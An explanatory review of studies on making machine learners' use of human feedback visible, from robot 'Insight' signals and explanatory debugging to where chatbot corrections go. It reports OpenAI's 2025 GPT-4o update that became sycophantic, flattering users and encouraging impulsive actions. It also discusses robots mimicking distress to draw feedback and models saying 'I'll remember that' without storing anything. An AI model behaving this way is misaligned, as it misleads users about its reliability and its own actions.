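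*Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* concludes that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher. The results don't support this. The paper reports no test of what participants thought the robot had learned, and the robot's gaze alone could account for their earlier feedback. In the ratings, participants attributed more feelings to the expressive robot and liked it better.

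Hilpert and colleagues use the same error for a signal called Insight, which is meant to correct the belief that a failing or exploring agent isn't learning. Insight is the average size of the temporal-difference error over the last N steps:

Insight_t = (|δ_{t−1}| + |δ_{t−2}| + … + |δ_{t−N}|) / N

Insight is an average over several steps because a teacher could easily miss a signal that lasted for only one. The simulation uses N = 5 steps. If the cleaning robot's last five errors are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0, Insight is 1.6 / 5 = 0.32.

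The vertical bars in the formula remove any minus signs. If the last error were −1.0 instead, because the robot had broken a vase, Insight would still be 0.32. Hilpert and colleagues chose this on the grounds that teachers need to know how much the robot is learning, and that a bad surprise can teach it as much as a good one. But a teacher who sees only the signal can't tell whether a surprise was good or bad.

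They tested the signal on the simulated cleaning robot in its eight-by-eight grid and averaged the results over five 300-attempt runs with different random seeds. The highest peaks came within the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's reward visibly rose. Once the robot had settled on a good route, the peak moved back from the exit towards the start over successive attempts, showing the backward movement of credit that teachers can't see in the robot's behaviour. Later the signal faded almost everywhere, apart from occasional spikes when the robot explored.

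The signal stayed high at the vases. If the value of the next square is zero, the robot's first collision produces an error of −1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each further collision reduces the size of the error by a tenth, so the seventh still produces an error of about −0.53. A robot that soon learns to avoid vases doesn't hit them often enough for the error to disappear.

Hilpert and colleagues suggest that teachers read the signal together with the robot's behaviour. If Insight is low and the robot does what the teacher wants, the teacher can stop. If the robot does something else, it needs more instruction. This seems sensible, but no teacher has tried it. The simulation tested only the signal itself, and nobody knows whether people would understand it or teach better with it. Hilpert and colleagues also leave open how a robot should express the signal.

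There are also reasons to doubt that the signal measures learning. If the learning rate were zero, the agent would learn nothing, but it would keep making the same errors and Insight would stay high. Random rewards cause a similar problem. If a square gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best estimate of its value is 0.5, and every visit then produces an error of 0.5, even when the agent has nothing left to learn.

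Conversely, if all values start at zero, Insight is zero until the robot first receives a reward or a penalty. Strictly speaking, then, Insight measures surprise, which is a good guide to learning in a small, predictable grid but may not be in a busy kitchen.

A smaller problem is the formula for the error. Hilpert and colleagues calculate it from the value of the action the robot takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best action available. The two differ when the robot is about to explore. A designer who wants an accurate signal should display the error that the update used.

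### Did the feedback cause the change?

All these signals show something about the agent, but a teacher also wants to know what it did with a particular piece of feedback.

| Signal | Was the feedback received? | How was it understood? | What did it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze before acting (Sophie) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown; reveals which options are open |
| Uncertainty graph | Yes, the bar drops | Not shown | Only how much feedback the agent has on similar boards |
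| Graph of lines cleared | Not shown | Not shown | Overall performance, whatever the cause |
| Predicted bin | Visible if the next prediction changes | Partly, from how the prediction changes | Visible for similar objects |
| Facial expression (iCub) | Perhaps, if the face changes at once | Not shown | Whether the last step went better or worse than expected |
| Insight | Not shown | Not shown | That something surprised the agent |

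Displayed predictions come closest to answering all three questions, mainly because they refer to the task. A teacher who sees the learner move towards bin 1 knows what that means and can check whether it is right. But predictions work so well here because sorting takes one decision per object. In a longer task, a single demonstration might change what the agent does much later, so the teacher would have to see predictions for situations that hadn't come up yet.

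It is especially hard to tell what caused a change in Insight. In the simulation, all rewards came from the environment and nobody gave the robot feedback. If a designer added a teacher, the effect on Insight would depend on the learning rule. When critique counts as reward, it is part of the error. In the earlier example from Radiation World, the first "bad" produced an error of −1.05, which would add 0.21 to Insight for five steps. A collision with a vase during those steps would also raise Insight, and the teacher couldn't tell the two effects apart.

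Under the other four rules, feedback wouldn't directly change Insight, because TAMER and COACH don't calculate a temporal-difference error, and policy shaping and Newtonian Action Advice keep feedback separate from the stored values. A policy-shaping agent, for instance, could take in all the teacher's feedback without any immediate change in Insight. Insight would change only later, if the feedback led the agent to steps with outcomes it hadn't predicted.

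A designer could avoid this by splitting the signal. In Radiation World, −1 of the −1.05 came from the teacher and −0.05 from everything else, so a display could show the two parts in different colours, each with a plus or minus sign. For TAMER, it could show the difference between the teacher's judgement and the agent's prediction of it. None of these experiments tested such a display.

One version of Sophie showed teachers the effect of their feedback without a display. When the teacher gave negative feedback, Sophie could undo its last action, for example by putting an object back. According to MacQuarrie, this helped people feel that Sophie was no longer ignoring their criticism, and Sophie also learned faster. The reversal shows that Sophie received the criticism and which action it applied to, but not whether Sophie will repeat the mistake later.

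### Signals that steer the teacher

If a signal can change how much people teach, a designer can use it to get more feedback. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues built a Tetris agent that played worse when its teacher gave less feedback. They hoped that teachers would respond to misbehaviour by paying more attention, as parents and schoolteachers often do, and that the extra feedback would help the agent learn.

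The software tracked how often the teacher had responded to recent pieces, weighting each piece one-fifth as heavily as the one after it. If a teacher had responded to every piece and then did not respond to one, the tracked frequency fell from 100% to 20%. If the teacher did not respond to two in a row, it fell to 4%. As the frequency fell, the agent became more likely to choose a placement it had ranked low, or even the worst one available.

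Knox and colleagues assigned 79 students to three groups. In the first, the agent always made the move it rated best. In the second, it reacted to silence as just described. In the third, it misbehaved on a schedule copied from someone else's session, so its behaviour did not depend on its own teacher.

The plan failed in the full sample. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, and the agents that always made their best move learned significantly better than the others. When Knox and colleagues looked only at the 36 successful teachers, the agent that reacted to silence received more feedback than the well-behaved one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The evidence that misbehaviour attracts feedback is therefore weaker than the evidence that it harms learning.

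Knox and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the harm. Feedback on bad moves may help an agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needs to distinguish the best few. Or the misbehaviour may have frustrated people into giving worse feedback. Teachers can also stop commenting because the agent is doing well. They would then see it get worse at once, and might reasonably think it had forgotten the lesson.

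In another experiment from the same article, 30 students believed they were criticising a recording of a Tetris agent, but the agent was learning from their feedback. Another 27 knew they were teaching. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback, and their agents learned about equally well. Knox and colleagues conclude that designers do not need to deceive people about their role.

In a simple task with two buttons, people taught just as well when they thought their feedback had no effect, which raises doubt about how much signals can achieve. Showing people the effect of their feedback may do more to help them decide when to stop or change their approach than to improve each judgement. But these were students who had agreed to judge the agent's moves, and somebody at home who thought the feedback did nothing would probably give up.

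Emotional signals can also mislead people. Hilpert and colleagues call the lasting peaks at the vases "trauma-like" and think the metaphor might help people understand why a robot avoids a particular corner, though they say nobody should take it literally. They warn that people may come to see the robot as more sentient or more capable than it is, and that a robot could mimic distress to get more feedback. To reduce these risks, they insist that the signal reflect the actual learning update.

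That rules out faked distress, but people can also respond unhelpfully to an accurate signal. Suppose the robot breaks a vase and shows a large negative error as an unhappy face. A sympathetic teacher may praise its next move to cheer it up, and a robot that treats praise as reward will then rate that move more highly, whether or not it was a good one. Li and colleagues found a hint of something similar. In the group that saw the uncertainty graph, people who scored higher on an empathy test trained worse agents (r = −0.73). This was one of 24 correlations they tested, so it may be a coincidence.

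Before adding a signal, a designer should therefore work out the easiest way for a teacher to change it. People can lower the uncertainty bar by pressing any button and make an unhappy face happy by giving undeserved praise. To correct a wrong prediction about where an object belongs, they have to do what a good teacher would do anyway and show the learner something it hasn't yet learned.

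## Explain the effect of a correction without misplacing trust

A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, can show the effect of a correction more easily than a game agent can. The agent has to return to the same square before its teacher can see whether "bad" changed anything. An email classifier can re-sort the whole inbox immediately after each correction, and the interface can mark every message that changed folders. But people who see this much of a system may trust it too much or too little.

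### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, propose that a system should explain each prediction and let the user correct it by editing the explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program with a Hockey folder, a Baseball folder and a pile of unsorted messages. It works in three steps:

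1. **Show the reasons.** For each message, EluciDebug displays the words that influenced the prediction. The colour of a word shows which folder it favours, and its size shows how strongly. Below the words, a bar graph compares the sizes of the two folders, which also affect the prediction.
2. **Let the user change them.** Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder. The user can add or remove words, drag a bar up or down, and undo any number of changes.
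3. **Show what the change did.** Green and red arrows mark each message whose confidence rose or fell, and a grey background marks those that switched folders.

Kulesza and colleagues want explanations to be true to the model and cover everything it uses, without overwhelming people. They therefore chose a model simple enough to explain in full and started it with only ten words. When a language model explains itself in fluent prose, there is no such guarantee that the reasons it gives are the real ones.

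The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each folder c for a message d:

Pr(c | d) ∝ Pr(c) × Π Pr(w | c)^f

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

Pr(c) is the folder's share of the sorted messages. The word w occurs f times in the message and F times in the messages already in the folder. The extra count p, normally 1, prevents a word that is new to a folder from reducing the whole score to zero. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. When the user drags a bar, EluciDebug changes p.

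Suppose each folder holds five messages, and the ten words occur ten times in total in each folder, so both sums come to 20. "Toronto" has occurred once in Hockey and never in Baseball, so its probability is 2/20 in Hockey and 1/20 in Baseball. The probability of "season" is 3/20 in Hockey and 4/20 in Baseball. The odds that a message containing both words belongs in Hockey are therefore 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

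But Toronto also has a baseball team, so the user drags the hockey bar for "Toronto" down until its extra count is zero. The word's probability in Hockey falls to 1/19. The table shows the effect on four messages, using probabilities of 4/20 in Hockey and 1/20 in Baseball for "ice", and 1/20 in Hockey and 3/20 in Baseball for "pitcher".

| Words in the message | Before | After | What the user sees |
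|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, season | 60% Hockey | 55% Baseball | Grey background: the message has moved |
| Toronto, ice | 89% Hockey | 82% Hockey | Red arrow |
| Toronto, pitcher | 60% Baseball | 73% Baseball | Green arrow |
| Ice, season | 75% Hockey | 77% Hockey | Green arrow |

The last message changes even though "Toronto" isn't in it, because each of the other hockey words now makes up a slightly larger share of the total. Few users would predict this, but the arrow shows them that it happened.

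If the user had instead filed the first message under Baseball, the classifier would have counted both "Toronto" and "season" as baseball words and treated Baseball as the larger folder. The probability of Hockey for the message about ice and the season would have dropped from 75% to 71%. A label gives the classifier the correct folder but not the user's reason for choosing it, so it can change the weight of words the user had no objection to.

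If the extra count were fixed, the user's adjustment would matter less as the folders filled up. EluciDebug rescales the count to prevent this, whereas some of the reward learners described earlier are designed to let the teacher's influence fade.

### What people gained from editing words

Kulesza and colleagues gave 40 people the full version of EluciDebug and 37 a version without explanations, in which that group could only file messages. None of the participants had more than introductory programming experience. They started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

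People with the full version filed 47 messages on average, compared with 182 in the other group, but they also added about 35 words, removed 8 and made 18 adjustments. Their classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the messages a classifier puts in a folder belong there with how many of those that belong there it finds.)

However, the comparison favoured the full version, because the labelling group's classifiers always used exactly ten words while the others used about 36. When the researchers retrained all the classifiers on every word in the messages people had filed, the labelling group's scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. Editing words is therefore efficient when there are few labelled messages, but it doesn't replace a large number of labels.

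The full version also seemed to improve understanding. Participants had to explain why a classifier would put short messages in a particular category, and those who had used the full version scored 15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4 for the other group. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. However, only the full-version group had a list of the important words during the test, so some of them may have looked up the answers. Both groups did badly on the effect of category size, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, although the full version had shown it in a graph under every prediction.

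People rated the full version as more helpful (4.8 versus 4.3 out of 6) and did not report more effort. One participant in the labelling group found the software annoying because he "didn't know what it was basing its predictions off of". People using the full version could see the basis for its predictions, but they also had more control, so the experiment can't show which of the two they valued.

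### Trust and warranted trust

An explanation that increases people's trust in a system may or may not be an improvement. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and it is warranted to the extent that it matches how well the system performs. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time. An explanation that lowers a user's estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 80% makes their trust more warranted, while one that lowers it from 80% to 70% makes it less so. If a study reports only that trust fell, readers can't tell which of these happened.

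By this standard, an explanation that shows a model is weak should lower trust. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to labelling tools that use active learning, in which the software picks the items where its predictions are least certain for a person to label. Someone who can judge how good the model has become also knows when to stop labelling.

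Their experiment tests whether trust is warranted. Participants judge whether customers earn more than $80,000 a year. One version of the tool only asks for the answer, another also shows the model's prediction, and a third adds a chart of how much each attribute, such as occupation, contributed to that prediction. Each participant labels 20 customers for a model that has learned from two examples and is right 50–55% of the time, and another 20 for a model that has learned from 200 more examples. If the chart helps people judge the model, it should widen the gap in trust between the poor model and the better one, whatever its effect on average trust.

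Ghai and colleagues also warn that a persuasive explanation may lead people to agree with the model, and active learning gives them the cases the model is least certain about. Their labels would then repeat the model's guesses instead of correcting them.

Average trust also doesn't show whether people know which predictions to rely on. A user who has seen that the classifier treats "Toronto" as a hockey word can check only the messages that mention it. Knowing this is more useful than trusting the whole classifier slightly less.

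### Explanations with and without a way to respond

To find out whether explanation or control makes the difference, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied them separately in *No Explainability without Accountability*, using the same hockey and baseball messages. Participants reviewed 20 predictions by a classifier that was supposed to sort their boss's email. Half saw the classifier's three most influential words highlighted in each message. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the predicted folder, and a third named three words that the classifier should use. The classifier was right about 76.5% of test messages in the first experiment, which had 178 participants, and 94.4% in the second, which had 180.

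With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. People who saw explanations and couldn't respond were the worst off, but only because both effects counted against them. The combination brought no extra penalty. (The article gives p = .094 for the interaction, but the reported F of .06 corresponds to about .94.)

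Smith-Renner and colleagues expected people to be frustrated by seeing faults they couldn't fix. Participants' comments suggest that the faults themselves were the main problem and that the highlighted words drew attention to them. One participant complained that the classifier often hadn't picked the best words.

With the stronger classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. Trust depended on the combination of the two. People who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't ask for detailed feedback without giving an explanation. That may be good advice, but the one significant comparison shows only that asking for words can reduce trust, not that an explanation would restore it.

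The researchers describe the effect of explanations in the first experiment as negative. The effect looks better if the aim is warranted trust, because explanations lowered trust in a classifier that got about one message in four wrong and had no clear overall effect on trust in one that was nearly always right. However, the two classifiers were used in separate experiments, and neither tested whether any individual's trust matched the classifier's accuracy.

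Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the classifier would use their feedback after the task, and applied it only once the study was over. The words participants had named raised the weaker classifier's accuracy to 86.2%, and the corrected labels raised it to 83.6%. Seeing explanations made almost no difference to how useful the feedback was. The gains with EluciDebug may therefore come more from the richer feedback than from the explanations, although people who never see the result of their feedback have little chance to learn from an explanation.

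Of the 60 people in the first experiment who gave the classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly classify a message it had previously got wrong. Only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. Explanations did not strengthen the belief that it would improve, although the researchers had predicted they would. A designer whose system doesn't learn from its users should tell them so, because about half may assume that it does.

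### Does correcting a system lower trust in it?

Feedback raised trust in Smith-Renner's weaker classifier, but another experiment from the same year found the opposite. For *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. One group corrected the boxes and believed the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. The other group only said whether the boxes were right and believed their answers would go to the researchers.

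The researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance, with 18 images wrong in every version. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Those who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, even when it was improving. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 4% and 5% of the variation in the ratings.

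Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the errors stuck in people's minds because they had spent time fixing them. If so, the loss of trust was unwarranted, since both groups had seen the same number of errors.

The groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed would happen to their answers. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tests these differences separately in a new version of the experiment, with 107 people and a constant accuracy of 80%. Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect on anything measured. Compared with people who only judged boxes, those who corrected them thought the system had changed for the worse, but by a very narrow margin.

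The new experiment only weakly supports the original finding. It found no significant effect on trust, and the effect on estimated accuracy fell just short of significance (the article gives p = 0.050, though the reported F implies about 0.057). Yet the abstract claims that feedback lowered both. Two of the four groups consisted of participants from 2020, so the experiment isn't an independent replication.

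Two further experiments in the 2026 article used a text classifier that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. All participants saw the five words that contributed most to each decision. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the decision and rated the words, and others did both and also chose better words. Among 144 online workers and 94 students, the kind of feedback they gave, if any, had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy.

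Instead, people in every group thought the classifier was getting better, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. With the faces, everyone had thought the system was getting worse. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to how subjective the tasks are. Correcting a box round a face fixes an obvious mistake, whereas choosing the most relevant words lets people bring the system closer to their own way of thinking.

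That can't be the whole explanation, because people who gave no feedback also thought the classifier had improved when it hadn't, and they had no reason to think they were influencing it. They may have found the explanations convincing, since only the text classifier provided them, or they may have become used to the task. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. Whatever the cause, a designer shouldn't treat users' belief that a system has improved as evidence that their corrections worked.

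### When a closer look undermines confidence

What a person thought beforehand can also affect whether an explanation raises or lowers their confidence. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) asked people to write about an emotional experience while a program called the E-meter rated how positive the text was. The E-meter added up the emotional weights of individual words, and its ratings differed from the writers' own by about 16 points out of 100 on average. One version showed only the overall rating, and the other also highlighted each word in a colour from green to red.

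In interviews with 12 students, the highlights reassured some and unsettled others. One student had thought the program was inaccurate until the highlights showed that it processed text word by word. The program had treated a friend's arrest as partly good news because of the words "best friend", and the student now made excuses for the mistake. Another student had formed a theory from the overall rating, but the highlights contradicted it.

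Springer and Whittaker then tested 41 people online. They measured how far the E-meter had missed each person's expectations as the gap E between the writer's own rating of the text and the rating the writer thought the E-meter had given. With W = 1 for people who saw highlights and 0 for the others, their model of perceived accuracy is

accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74E − 1.41W + 1.06EW

If the E-meter matched the writer's view exactly, the formula predicts a rating of 7.0 without highlights and 5.6 with them. If it was two steps off, the formula predicts 3.5 and 4.2. The two predictions are equal at a gap of about 1.3 steps. The highlights therefore lowered confidence when the result seemed right to the writer and raised it when the result seemed wrong.

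Springer and Whittaker advise designers to consider when people need an explanation, because explaining a result that already looks right may only undermine confidence in it. But some of that confidence was unwarranted. One participant noticed that the E-meter had counted "thrilled" as very positive in the phrase "I was not thrilled". That error is a good reason to expect mistakes in other texts, even if the overall rating was right this time.

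The reassurance is harder to justify. The people reassured were those whose texts the E-meter had just misjudged, and knowing why it misread a text doesn't make it more accurate. An explanation can make a failure seem reasonable without giving people reason to expect fewer failures.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict disappears if people judge a system by what the task makes them notice. Correcting boxes makes them dwell on errors. Highlighted words reveal either a flaw in a program that seemed to work or a method in one that seemed random. With Smith-Renner's classifiers, the highlights revealed bad reasons in one experiment and good reasons in the other.

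The studies also differ in whether feedback had any effect. Only EluciDebug and Ghai's labelling tool changed in response to corrections while people were using them. Smith-Renner's participants had to trust that their feedback would have an effect. Honeycutt's participants either waited 45 seconds for an update that never happened or expected no update, and the E-meter accepted no corrections. These designs kept conditions equal, but they provide little evidence about the frustration or trust of someone who makes a correction and sees it work.

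Some evidence suggests that this matters. Kulesza and colleagues cite research in which people gave a learning thermostat less feedback when it seemed not to use it. According to earlier work that Honeycutt and colleagues review, people who feel that their feedback has changed nothing can end up more frustrated than if they had never been able to give any. Participants made a similar complaint about Krening's critique agent.

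An experiment could test this by giving all participants EluciDebug's explanations and word bars but hiding the arrows and grey backgrounds from half of them. Both groups could make the same corrections, but only one would immediately see what each correction did. None of these studies isolates that difference, although it is the one that matters most for transparency of feedback use.

The advice on frustration is tentative because only Smith-Renner and colleagues reported separate ratings of frustration with a classifier. Explanations seem most likely to reduce frustration when the system looks broken but follows a method people can understand, or when people can act on what they learn and see the result. They are likely to increase frustration when they expose a poor model, especially one that people can't correct.

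Giving people control over a system can also lead them to trust it more than they should. Honeycutt and colleagues describe a tool that recommended research papers and let some users adjust how it weighed its sources. These users found the same recommendations more relevant than users without that control did, and they tended to accept one right after making an adjustment. In some experiments, people have been satisfied even with controls that did nothing.

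For this reason, the message shown after a correction should report how accuracy changed as well as what moved. In the Toronto example, it might read: "One message moved to Baseball. On 20 messages you sorted earlier, the classifier is now right about 16, up from 15." The classifier must not have learned from those 20 messages, or the figure will overstate its accuracy. A test this small gives only a rough estimate, and a gain of one message could be luck, but if the number went down, the user would know to press undo.

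## Tell users of chatbots and language-model agents what their feedback changes

EluciDebug could report the effect of every correction because it immediately applied each one to a single small model. A remark to a chatbot can end up in several places, and in most of them it doesn't change the model itself.

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, which are large neural networks that produce text. Apart from chance, a model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that the developer set in training. The context is the text the model receives with each request, including the conversation so far and anything the product adds. A language-model agent uses the same kind of model to act, for example by editing files. A user's correction normally changes only the context, and the weights stay the same until the developer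 trains a new version.

Suppose a user is building a website with a coding agent. The agent deletes a folder of old photographs, and the user types, "Ask me before you delete anything." The effect of this feedback depends on where it goes.

### Where a correction can go

| Where it goes | What changes | For whom | How soon | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The text the model works from | This user, in this conversation | The next reply | Watch what the agent does next |
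| Saved memory | Notes that the product can use in later conversations | This user; in Claude Code, one project on one computer | Usually the next conversation | Open the memory settings, or type /memory in Claude Code |
| An instruction file | Text that the product loads in every session | Everyone who works with that file | The next session | Type /context all in Claude Code |
| A rating | A record that the developer may use in training | Possibly every user of a later model | No stated date | The user can't |
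| Nowhere | Nothing | Nobody | Never | Often there is no sign |

Feedback given in the conversation takes effect fastest, but it may not last even until the end of the session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can compact a long conversation, replacing it with a summary to free up space. Anthropic's documentation, as of 24 November 2026, warns that instructions given only in conversation can disappear when this happens. The user may still see the instruction on the screen, but the model may no longer receive it.

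A saved memory outlasts the conversation. If the user asks Claude Code to remember the rule about deleting, it writes a note to a folder for that project on that computer. The note doesn't reach the user's other computers. Nor does it normally reach subagents, the helpers the main agent starts for parts of a job, so a subagent could still delete a folder without asking. Claude's chat apps instead save memories to the user's account. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (August 2026), if the user changes a memory during a conversation, the change applies from the next conversation.

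Claude Code loads a plain-text instruction file, CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session and again after compaction. Anthropic recommends adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake twice or when the user types the same correction as last time. Teams usually share the project's file, so one person's correction can change how the agent behaves for colleagues who never saw the mistake.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send the developer far more than a written correction does. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (August 2026), a rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (December 2025) describes a similar rule for personal accounts. When a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates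 it from the user's ID and may train on it. An article of the same title for business customers (August 2026) applies the rule to companies whose conversations Anthropic doesn't train on by default, although their administrators can switch the rating buttons off.

None of these three articles promises that a rating will change the current conversation, or offers a way to find out what became of it. (Conversations without a rating can also feed training if the user's settings allow it.)

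A correction has no effect after the chat ends unless it is stored somewhere. ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats create no memories, so what a user teaches there is normally lost when the chat ends. Claude also refuses to save certain facts, such as immigration status, even when asked, but it tells the user so. A user who deletes a bad paragraph and closes the window without comment has given no feedback.

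### What many ratings did to GPT-4o

Of these routes, only training can change the model for everyone, and raters can't control what effect their ratings have on it. For example, in April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training the model by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

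A small calculation shows how this can happen without anybody asking for flattery. Suppose people ask ChatGPT about risky business plans. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal, and 60% of raters like it. A flattering reply scores 0.6, and 90% like it. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the total scores are:

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

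The two replies score the same when w is 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.69, and at 0.5 the flattering one does, 0.75 to 0.70. These numbers are invented, and real training combines many more signals. But someone who pressed thumbs-up because a reply was kind about their business plan would have been saying honestly that they liked it, without knowing the weight, how other people had voted or what else was in the update.

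OpenAI's checks before the launch did not prevent the sycophancy. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, using measures that included the same thumbs ratings. The users seemed to like the new model, but a test based on ratings is a poor way to catch a fault that ratings encourage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and chose to launch.

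The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the old version on Monday, and the restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

This is the company's own account, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. Ratings may not have caused the problem alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Still, the case shows that a developer can't honestly tell raters what a thumbs-up will do, since that depends on other raters and on decisions the developer hasn't made yet. The developer can only tell them what data the product sends, who receives it, and how it might be used.

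In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, o.auth asks whether the presence of the buttons means that the company is training on the chat. The first reply points to the training setting, which o.auth already knew about. Under the August 2026 rule, the answer depends on whether the user presses a button. One thread can't show how common the confusion is, but the mistake is easy to make, because a user who has turned training off has good reason to think that the company won't train on the chat.

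### How often people correct these systems

The largest record of corrections is in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents from more than 700 public software projects. The sessions contain over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command. A language model labelled each prompt, and the researchers checked such labels against those of human experts.

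In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, so users stepped in roughly 16 times as often as it asked.

The labelling model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or higher on a 100-point scale of success, and human raters gave similar scores to a sample of 100, so the figures above don't mean that half of the agents' work was useless. Many corrections probably come from people who know what they want and are simply refining the work. The developers had also chosen to publish their session logs, and such early adopters may correct agents more than most people do.

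Feedback looks scarcer outside coding. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in fewer than 4% of them, much of it as brief as "wrong". This conflicts with the coding result less than it seems to, because many of the ChatGPT conversations may have been single questions, whereas the average coding session had about 13 prompts, and a programmer can often see at once that the code doesn't run. The researchers also defined feedback differently. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that programmers' behaviour is typical.

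Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people to find out why users give so little useful feedback. Eleven had experience with complex tasks. The other five, including schoolteachers and retired people, mostly asked for things like recommendations or medical help. Four of these five said or agreed that they hadn't known they could give feedback. One explained that ChatGPT had never asked for any.

The experienced users knew they could correct the system but doubted that corrections helped. One described a chatbot that "apologized but repeats the same answer." Ten of the 16 complained that chatbots lose track of the original goal. People also found it hard to explain what was wrong, so they often just repeated the request.

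Users' frustration tends to grow in stages. One participant usually yells at the chatbot three or four times and then starts a new chat. Others switch to another product or finish the job themselves. Yelling appears in the log, but a user who gives up may look exactly like one who succeeded, because both stop typing. Baumann and colleagues can't count sessions that people abandoned before recording them. They calculate that if these sessions were 10% of the total and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9.

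Starting a new chat clears away the confusion, but it also discards any corrections that exist only in the old conversation, which users may not foresee. The user then has to teach the same things again, which will seem like further proof that the system doesn't listen. If the system saved some of the corrections to memory, the new chat starts with only those. A button for starting a new chat could list the corrections from the old one and offer to carry them over.

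These interviews cover corrections rather than ratings, and 16 people can't represent all users. But the interviews do suggest that some people still need to be told they can correct the system at all. People can also expect too much. About half of those who gave Smith-Renner's classifier no feedback still believed that it would correct an earlier mistake.

People who have used only one agent may misjudge how well it responds to instructions. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) gave 16 users of coding agents replays of their own recorded sessions in which three other agents did the work. A language model played the user and objected only to the kinds of behaviour the real user had objected to. Afterwards, 14 of the 16 changed how they ranked the agents, and 10 changed their first choice. Some also said they had learned how to steer agents. Because the user's replies were simulated, the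 experiment doesn't show that the new rankings were better, but it does suggest that people readily revise their first impressions when they can compare agents.

### "I'll remember that"

The user who asked the agent not to delete things may get the reply, "Understood, I'll remember that." This sentence is output from the language model, produced in the same way as any other. It is a natural thing to write after a correction, so the model may well write it whether or not the product stores anything. The next session will follow the rule only if four things happen:

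1. The software writes the rule to a memory or an instruction file.
2. The software loads it into the context of the later session.
3. The model interprets it as the user meant it.
4. The model acts on it when the occasion arises.

The reply shows that the message arrived, but it isn't evidence for any of these steps. Claude Code displays a separate notice, such as "Saved 2 memories", when it updates its memory files. That notice is better evidence for the first step because it reflects a file operation. The user can open the file to see whether the note says "Ask before deleting anything" or only "Ask before deleting photographs."

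Even a saved note may not reach the model later. Claude Code keeps an index of its memories and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first. If the index grows longer, the software still saves the whole file and prompts the model to shorten it, but the next session won't load anything past the limit. The index also points to longer notes in separate files, which the model opens only when it needs them, so a rule in one of those files doesn't help if the model never opens it.

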